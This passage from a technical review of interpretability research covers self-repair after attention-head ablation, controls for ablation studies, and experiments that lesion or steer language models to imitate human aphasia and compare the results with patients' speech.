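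Some self-repair occurred even when no later head or feed-forward layer could respond. The cause was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before the model reads it by dividing by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If removing a head makes the stream shorter, S falls to S′, and the model amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derived the resulting change in the right answer's logit:

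change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. With a ratio of 1.05, the logit would rise by about 0.23. In both cases, the rescaling has strengthened the contributions of all the other components, and none of them has taken over the head's function.

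The stream tends to get shorter because a useful head often pushes it in the same direction as other components. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in a small model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Because the head was most helpful on these tokens, it was probably more closely aligned with the other components there than elsewhere.

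It is unclear how much of self-repair comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate about 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of self-repair. The two differ. If self-repair restores 60% of the direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda say the number should be taken only as a sign that rescaling matters.

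Anti-erasure by a few feed-forward units accounted for some of the rest. In Llama-7B, one of the last layer's 11,008 units could often make up for 10% of a missing head's direct effect. But different units responded on different prompts. In a smaller model, no unit was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

They also discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds a provisional answer and each layer tends to reduce its remaining error. If an early head fails to copy a name, the error stays in the stream, where a later head can respond to it. In support, they report that GPT-2 small's backup heads start moving names when given the stream that the name movers normally read. However, heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to have such backups, so the hypothesis may apply only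 to some jobs.

### Whether later components switch on

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They say the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already responding, in the intact model, to the signal it removes. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two conditions, so they changed the signal gradually.

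They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, they found one or two feed-forward units that accounted for more than half of its preference for the right verdict. They then moved these core units from their normal activation towards their activation on the opposite statement. If a is the normal activation and a′ the opposite one, the activation at dose λ is

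a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 the unit is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it takes the value it would have for the opposite statement. Suppose its activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for a false one. Setting it to 2 removes the distinction. For a true statement, setting it to 0, as in zero ablation, gives a dose of −2, which pushes the unit well past its value for a false one. Zero ablation can therefore add a strong signal for the wrong answer.

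If a later component is a backup that waits for a failure, its contribution should stay level at first and then rise once the signal becomes weak enough. If it always responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution at dose λ = own contribution + γλ

Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of them had a negative slope, meaning they contributed more to the right verdict as the core signal weakened. Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual over this range, although other smooth curves might fit as well.

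A component with a negative slope may have supported the right answer even before the lesion. For example, if its own contribution is 2 and its slope is −1, it adds 1 to the right answer in the intact model and 2 when the core signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues did find components that opposed the right verdict in the intact models and supported it after a strong enough dose, but a negative slope also fits a backup that is always partly active. They report that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit had negative slopes.

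Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures may not conflict, because Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of whole heads, while Ahmad and colleagues changed only one or two units along a single contrast. They also chose components that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so their results can't show how common each kind of response is across a model. They have strong evidence that some apparent self-repair is a response already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence that all of it is.

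Training can also change how much self-repair occurs. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one name mover head during further training on the name task. Self-repair of this head grew steadily and then changed abruptly. Removing a head can therefore do less damage after further training on the task it performs.

### Controls for ablation studies

Researchers have no agreed way to tell when an ablation has disturbed a model too much for the result to be useful. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of the field, calls this an open problem and notes that even mean ablation can produce abnormal activity on unusual inputs.

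Some researchers accept the disturbance for a limited purpose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to test whether a small circuit can do a task alone. The researchers argue that abnormal activity outside the circuit should usually harm performance, so the test is more likely to underrate a circuit than overrate it. They also removed the circuit itself, and performance collapsed. But their circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

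Another simple check is to repeat an experiment with a different substitute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. A conclusion that holds for only one substitute may depend more on the substitute than on the missing component.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that researchers who try to zero one head sometimes zero part of the attention layer's final output instead, where the model has already mixed all the heads together. Suppose two heads produce 1 and 3, and the layer outputs their sum and their difference, 4 and −2. Removing the first head gives 3 and −3, and removing the second gives 1 and 1. Setting the first number of the final output to zero gives 0 and −2, which matches neither.

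The same study recommends a measure that can still rise or fall, since a model that is right on every example can lose confidence without losing accuracy. It also recommends choosing heads on one set of examples and testing them on another. On the second set, removing its five most important heads out of 144 did more harm than removing randomly chosen heads, including heads from the same layers. The evidence that the five were specific to the task was much less robust. A head can be important without being specialised, so testing for specialisation requires comparing tasks as well as heads.

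Heads also differ in how much they add to the stream, so removing one head may be a more severe lesion than removing another. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for size in an image network that combines attention with another type of layer. It compares removing a block with other disturbances of the same size at the same place. If these do as much harm, the deficit is no evidence that the block's particular contribution mattered.

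## Language models damaged to imitate aphasia, since 2024

In the 1990s, modellers had to build a small network for each language disorder they wanted to imitate, as Hinton and Shallice did for deep dyslexia. Language models already write fluently about almost anything, so since 2024 several groups have damaged them to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, and compared their output with what patients say. Some hope to try out therapies on the damaged models instead of patients, while others want to use clinical categories to learn how the models are organised.

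### The types of aphasia and the tests for them

Clinicians distinguish types of aphasia by what a patient can still do. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in short phrases that lack grammatical words and endings, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The two groups also differ in comprehension. People with conduction aphasia mainly have trouble repeating what someone else says. People with transcortical motor aphasia speak haltingly but repeat well, and people with anomic aphasia mainly have trouble finding words. Nathan Roll and colleagues caution in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that these types are not natural kinds.

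The Western Aphasia Battery, a widely used clinical test, scores spontaneous speech out of 20 and comprehension, repetition and naming out of 10 each. The total gives the Aphasia Quotient:

AQ = 2 × (speech + comprehension + repetition + naming)

An aphasia quotient below 93.8 out of 100 counts as aphasia. The quotient measures severity, not type. A patient who loses five points on the naming subtest and one who loses five on the repetition subtest both score 90, so a clinician has to look at the subtest scores to tell them apart.

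A language model that only reads and writes text can't do test items that involve pictures or objects. Roll and colleagues therefore used the Text Aphasia Battery, which checks a written response for 21 symptoms, such as missing grammatical words or wandering off the topic. To compare models with people, most of these studies use AphasiaBank, a large collection of transcribed speech from patients and healthy speakers.

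### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by scanning people while they read sentences and strings of non-words, and noting where the activity differs. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 items long, and compared the activity of every unit at the output of every layer (131,072 units in a Llama model with 32 layers of 4,096 units each). They labelled the units that most reliably responded more strongly to sentences the model's "language units".

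The researchers ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models and gave the models three sets of language tests. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units, three times per model. Removing the top 0.125%, about 164 units in the Llama model, lowered the scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the top 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", whereas after a random lesion of the same size it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

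The models evidently need these units for language, but they may need them for everything else too. Patients with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand a question, so it fails any task put into words. The lesions therefore showed a deficit in language, but did not show that other abilities survived.

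AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared hard and easy arithmetic to look for units that support difficult reasoning, and they looked for units that support reasoning about other people's beliefs. They found evidence of specialised units for difficult reasoning in only three of ten models and for reasoning about beliefs in only four. They used one benchmark for each ability and no model larger than 13 billion weights. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) followed up with models of up to 90 billion weights and added a control that removed the least active units. This sometimes did more damage than removing the units that the comparison had picked out.

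Whether a model has a single language network also depends on how one looks for it. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with circuits for five tasks that also require reasoning or knowledge. In five models, the circuits for form shared few parts with the other circuits, but also few with one another. However, a circuit for one form task did better on other form tasks than on tasks requiring reasoning or knowledge, which suggests that circuits can do similar work even when they share few parts.

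In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer separation with 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and need different answers, such as "the key", which needs "is", and "the keys", which needs "are". For each task, they estimated which feed-forward units would change the answer most if given their values from the other input. They then swapped the values of the top 0.1% of units while the model did a different task.

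| Domain of the chosen units | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The swap could exaggerate this separation. The sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have the same grammar, so a grammar unit would have nearly the same value in both, and swapping it would do little harm even if the model needed it for arithmetic. But Han and colleagues got similar results with zero or mean ablation, which largely answers this objection. Their units also had a narrower role than AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units, because each had to affect the choice between two answers, not merely respond to sentences. This may be why the models could still reason without them.

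### Damage to every layer in turn

Roll and colleagues damaged every weight matrix, or table of weights, in every layer, one at a time, so they did not have to choose targets. They used five models with about a billion weights each: two versions of Llama 3.2, two of OLMo 2 and one of Gemma 3. Each layer of these models has seven weight matrices. To damage a matrix, they set each of its weights to zero with probability s. This severity, s, was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

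| Matrix | Its job | Example of output after damage |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Decide which tokens a head attends to | "The boy is pushing the girl", over and over (key) |
| Value and output | Decide what the head copies and how it adds this to the stream | "I have a mess.no that you. I have.Please." (value) |
| Gate and up | Set the activity of the feed-forward units | "the. the. the. the." (gate); "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." (up) |
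| Down | Adds the result to the stream | "It's a moment of intense, heartbreaking loss" (off the topic) |

The models responded to 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the symptoms in their responses. This gave 112,426 records from 2,528 lesions. Many were repeats, so the main comparisons between lesions use 44,527 records. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage. Among the seven matrices, damage to the down matrix produced the most symptoms.

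Roll and colleagues compared the mix of symptoms by squaring the difference in rate for each symptom, adding the squares and taking the square root. The difference was reliable but small, at 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), or 8.05 when the matrix was completely removed.

Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text. Of the eight largest differences, only two remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of symptoms tested. Unclear meaning was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward damage, and false starts were 1.0 point more common. Roll and colleagues describe attention damage as causing more pronunciation-like errors and harming fluency more, which is hard to reconcile with the result for false starts.

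Feed-forward lesions might be more severe than attention lesions. In two models, Roll and colleagues therefore paired each feed-forward lesion with an attention lesion that changed the next-word predictions and the final residual stream by about the same amount. The profiles within a pair still differed by a median of 27 points. But each profile came from only 20 responses, so even two lesions with the same underlying effect could produce quite different profiles. The results were similar when they replaced the weights with their average instead of zero. In Gemma, the targeted lesions shortened the responses and reduced their vocabulary, while random lesions of equal size did neither.

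The symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Missing word endings and grammatical words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and most problems with meaning peaked in the first half of the model. False starts and errors resembling mispronunciations peaked about 60% of the way through. Lesions in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. Where a symptom peaked doesn't show how common it was, and the pronunciation-like symptoms appeared in only about 0.2% of responses on average.

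### How close the match with patients was

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 AphasiaBank responses with the same labels, 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers. The table gives the average rate of the symptoms in each category.

| Symptoms | AphasiaBank | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
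| Pronunciation | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops, stock phrases and going off topic | 15.1% | 32.3% |

Word-finding failures appeared in 22.2% of human responses but only 0.3% of the models', while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of human responses and 43.4% of the models'. The overall symptom rate depends partly on how many mild lesions the study included, so the mix of symptoms is more informative.

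Human experts also marked symptoms in a smaller set of texts. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms were noticeably correlated, compared with only three in the models' texts. Of 306 human texts, 50 fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model texts did. The effects of some lesions resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but Roll and colleagues concluded that the differences from patients were much larger than these similarities.

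The researchers consider their dependence on Gemini a major limitation. A second model agreed with the broad difference between attention and feed-forward damage but not on every symptom. They also had the damaged models always choose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. In one check on Gemma, loops after gate damage disappeared when they added some randomness and penalised repeated words, so looping, the most common symptom, depended partly on how the model selected its words.

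### Experts for grammar and meaning

Two other studies used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. Researchers hoped this division would make functions easier to separate.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, replaced the weights of one expert at a time with random values. They tested how well the model handled meaning by comparing its similarity scores for 17,824 pairs of sentences with people's ratings. They tested how well it handled grammar with 26,000 pairs of sentences, counting how often it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

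Damaging any of 551 experts lowered the score for meaning, and damaging any of 1,020 lowered the score for grammar. As the model has only 1,024 experts, almost all of them counted as useful for grammar. The most damaging expert was the same on both tests. Wang and colleagues excluded four experts that were among the top 15 on both lists, then damaged the others in order of importance:

- Damage to the top 10% for meaning lowered the correlation with people's ratings from 0.569 to 0.107.
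- Damage to the top 10% for grammar lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 57.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

To imitate Wernicke's aphasia, the researchers damaged the 20% of components that ranked highest for meaning, and to imitate Broca's aphasia, the 10% that ranked highest for grammar. They then asked each model how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The "Wernicke" model wrote about "the process of a process", and the "Broca" model repeated the word "classic" five times.

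The evidence that the damaged models resemble patients consists mostly of such examples. Wang and colleagues did not compare these lesions with random lesions of the same size. They reported each lesion's effect only on the test they had used to rank the experts, so it is unclear whether the two lesions form a double dissociation.

Wang and colleagues next froze the damaged experts and retrained the rest of the model on everyday conversations. Accuracy on grammar rose from 57.4% to 65.4%, regaining about 44% of the loss. The score for meaning rose from 0.089 to 0.210, regaining about 25%. Training directly on sentences from the grammar test raised accuracy on other sentences from that test to 98.9%, far above the intact model's 75.4%. This looks more like new learning than recovery, but they did not give the intact model the same training, which would be needed to tell the two apart.

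In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, the same group chose its targets from patients' speech. They trained one copy of OLMoE on 313 samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. They did the same with OLMo, a similar model without experts. For each expert in OLMoE and each hidden unit in OLMo, they calculated

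score = Σ |slope of the error × weight|

summed over the component's weights and all the training steps. They damaged the highest-scoring components, up to 2% of the total, and used equal numbers of random components as a control. They scored the models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text.

Random lesions lowered the Aphasia Quotient somewhat, but targeted lesions lowered it more, especially at 2%. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a loss of about one point was enough to put them below the clinical cut-off. The size of the drop is therefore better evidence than whether a model fell below the cut-off.

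In OLMo, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia led to similarly low scores. In OLMoE, the lesion for Wernicke's aphasia did more harm, which the authors take as a sign that experts make functions easier to separate. But a difference in severity does not show that the lesions cause different types of impairment. The evidence for that comes mainly from sample answers, such as a bare "Yes" to "How are you today?" after OLMoE's "Broca" lesion, and a one-word answer is hardly enough to identify Broca's aphasia.

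The random control also doesn't show why the chosen components mattered. Some components may score highly whatever kind of speech a model learns. Training another copy on healthy speakers' speech and damaging its highest-scoring components would have tested this.

### When the symptom selects the lesion

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct search for lesions that produce a particular type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to sort text into five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, and "model scrambles", such as loops and stray brackets. It classified 83.3% of new transcripts correctly.

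Researchers asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They removed each attention head on its own and used a classifier to measure how far the answer moved towards the target class. They then removed heads together, starting with those that had the largest effect, until the classifier gave the target class a probability above 0.5. Finally, they restored any heads whose removal was unnecessary for this result. In Llama-2-13B, removing 101 heads changed a fluent story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

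The search reached its target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. The researchers compared it with eight other methods. The six guided by patients' transcripts succeeded in two to ten combinations, and the two guided by the classifier succeeded in 23 and 25. This comparison favours methods guided by the classifier, because the classifier was also used to judge success. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the damaged models' answers, so success was not merely a matter of producing meaningless text. Across a larger group of 11 models, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations.

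But the type of aphasia did not carry over to other prompts. When the researchers tested the lesions meant to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia on the other story and on new prompts, only one of 184 answers showed the intended type. The lesions still impaired the models' language in general. Across all the successful lesions, the typical model got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, down from 8.5 before the damage.

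Chance alone can produce this result, as it can produce some double dissociations. If 2% of lesions happen to make a particular answer look like Broca's aphasia, an experimenter who tries 500 independent lesions will almost certainly find at least one that does. On a new prompt, the chosen lesion again has only a 2% chance of producing an answer that looks like Broca's aphasia.

Further tests suggested that the intended symptoms depended on the exact combination of heads in a lesion. For most heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone removed those symptoms. But the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambles and only 13% as healthy speech. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. The researchers acknowledge this overlap and call the functions "densely entangled". They use the clinical types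 to describe failures and do not assume that a model has counterparts of Broca's or Wernicke's areas.

The other studies are circular to different degrees. Wang and colleagues ranked experts by their effect on the same tests they later used to measure the damage, so a large drop was to be expected. *Component-Level Lesioning* used patient transcripts to choose components and a different test to score them, which avoids this problem but leaves open whether the components are important in general. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by their activity and tested them on new tasks. Han and colleagues went further by choosing units on one task and damaging them during another. Roll and colleagues did not select lesions by their effects, so their comparison with patients avoids this circularity.

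### Lesioning compared with steering

The researchers behind *Language Impairment as a Lens* also used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream without removing anything. They had each model read transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, and calculated the difference between the average streams:

v = average stream for patients − average stream for healthy speakers

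They then added a multiple of v at one layer while the intact model generated text. According to the classifier, this produced Broca's aphasia in all 22 combinations of model and task, and Wernicke's aphasia in 12 of them.

Steering often worked on new prompts, unlike the lesions. At least one of two experts recognised the intended type in 44 of 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia and in 44 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. They saw Broca's aphasia in only 13 of the "Wernicke" answers and Wernicke's in nine of the "Broca" ones. The classifier found the intended type less often, in 67 of the 153 steered answers, but in only one of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models.

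Steering's advantage may come partly from how the researchers chose each intervention. For steering, they averaged over dozens or hundreds of transcripts and then tried 64 settings, combining eight layers with eight strengths. A search among sets of attention heads has far more possibilities, so it can fit the quirks of a single answer more closely. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lesions in general carry over less well than steering.

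Steering shows that a model can distinguish patients' speech from healthy speech and produce something like it when pushed towards it, but a model could do this simply because it can imitate many styles of writing. A lesion shows what the model can no longer do without the damaged part. The steering directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were also not independent, with a median cosine of at least 0.79 in every model and task.

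Removing the steering direction from a damaged model stopped the intended symptoms in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambles. Removing a random direction stopped the symptoms in 50 or 51 cases. The researchers therefore say that steering can remove the symptoms but does not restore normal language. They also note that they used only two English storytelling tasks and trained the classifier on just 259 scrambles.

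### Whether the results repeat across models

Broad differences replicate better than detailed ones. In Roll and colleagues' study, the difference between attention and feed-forward damage went in the same general direction in all five models, but the models came from only three families, too few for a strong statistical test. Training a model to follow instructions reduced its symptoms after damage by 81%, a much larger effect than the choice between attention and feed-forward damage. In a model with 7 billion weights, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers together.

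The effects of depth are less consistent. Roll and colleagues found that invented words were most common after damage to early layers. *Language Impairment as a Lens* cites work by Yang and colleagues in which damage to late layers produced invented words, while damage to early layers stopped the model from responding. Yang's group used models that name pictures, so the difference in task may explain the disagreement. Either way, a given depth may not have the same role in every model.

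*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a simpler test on 17 models. The researchers looked for units that mattered more for Chinese or for English, removed them and measured the loss in both languages. Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English units had a less reliable effect, so only five models showed a full double dissociation.

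If one language is more fragile than the other under either lesion, that difference could hide the specific effect of one of the lesions. Suppose the Chinese lesion harms Chinese by 3 points more than English, while the English lesion harms English by 1 point less than Chinese. If Chinese is simply 2 points more fragile, each lesion has a specific effect of 1 point on its own language. Adding the two differences cancels the difference in fragility and gives 3 − 1 = 2. This sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. However, when the researchers changed how they measured a unit's importance, only one result remained, which was that most models have some units specific to a language.

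### Similar symptoms and similar organisation

Even a close match in symptoms would be weak evidence that a model and a brain have the same organisation. A damaged model and a patient may both repeat a phrase, but the model may do so because its output is always the most probable next word. Text also leaves out the effort and timing that help clinicians recognise Broca's aphasia. A classifier or expert working only from text can therefore give the same label to two different faults.

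Han and colleagues instead ask whether tasks that use the same brain network also use the same units in a model. Grouping the 46 tasks by shared units largely recovered the four domains known from neuroscience. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the grouping separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the grouping reflects more than the vocabulary of the tasks. The results are evidence that the same abilities share parts in models and in brains, but they do not show that those parts compute in the same way or that damaging them in a model would cause a patient's symptoms.

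Roll and colleagues instead suggest that the symptoms matched poorly because the human types of aphasia depend on how the brain learns and processes language. If damage to any system that uses language led to the same types, their models should have shown them. The results count against the idea that these symptoms follow from the structure of language alone. But the models also differed from patients in what they had learned, how they produced words and how they were damaged, so the study can't show which of these differences is responsible.
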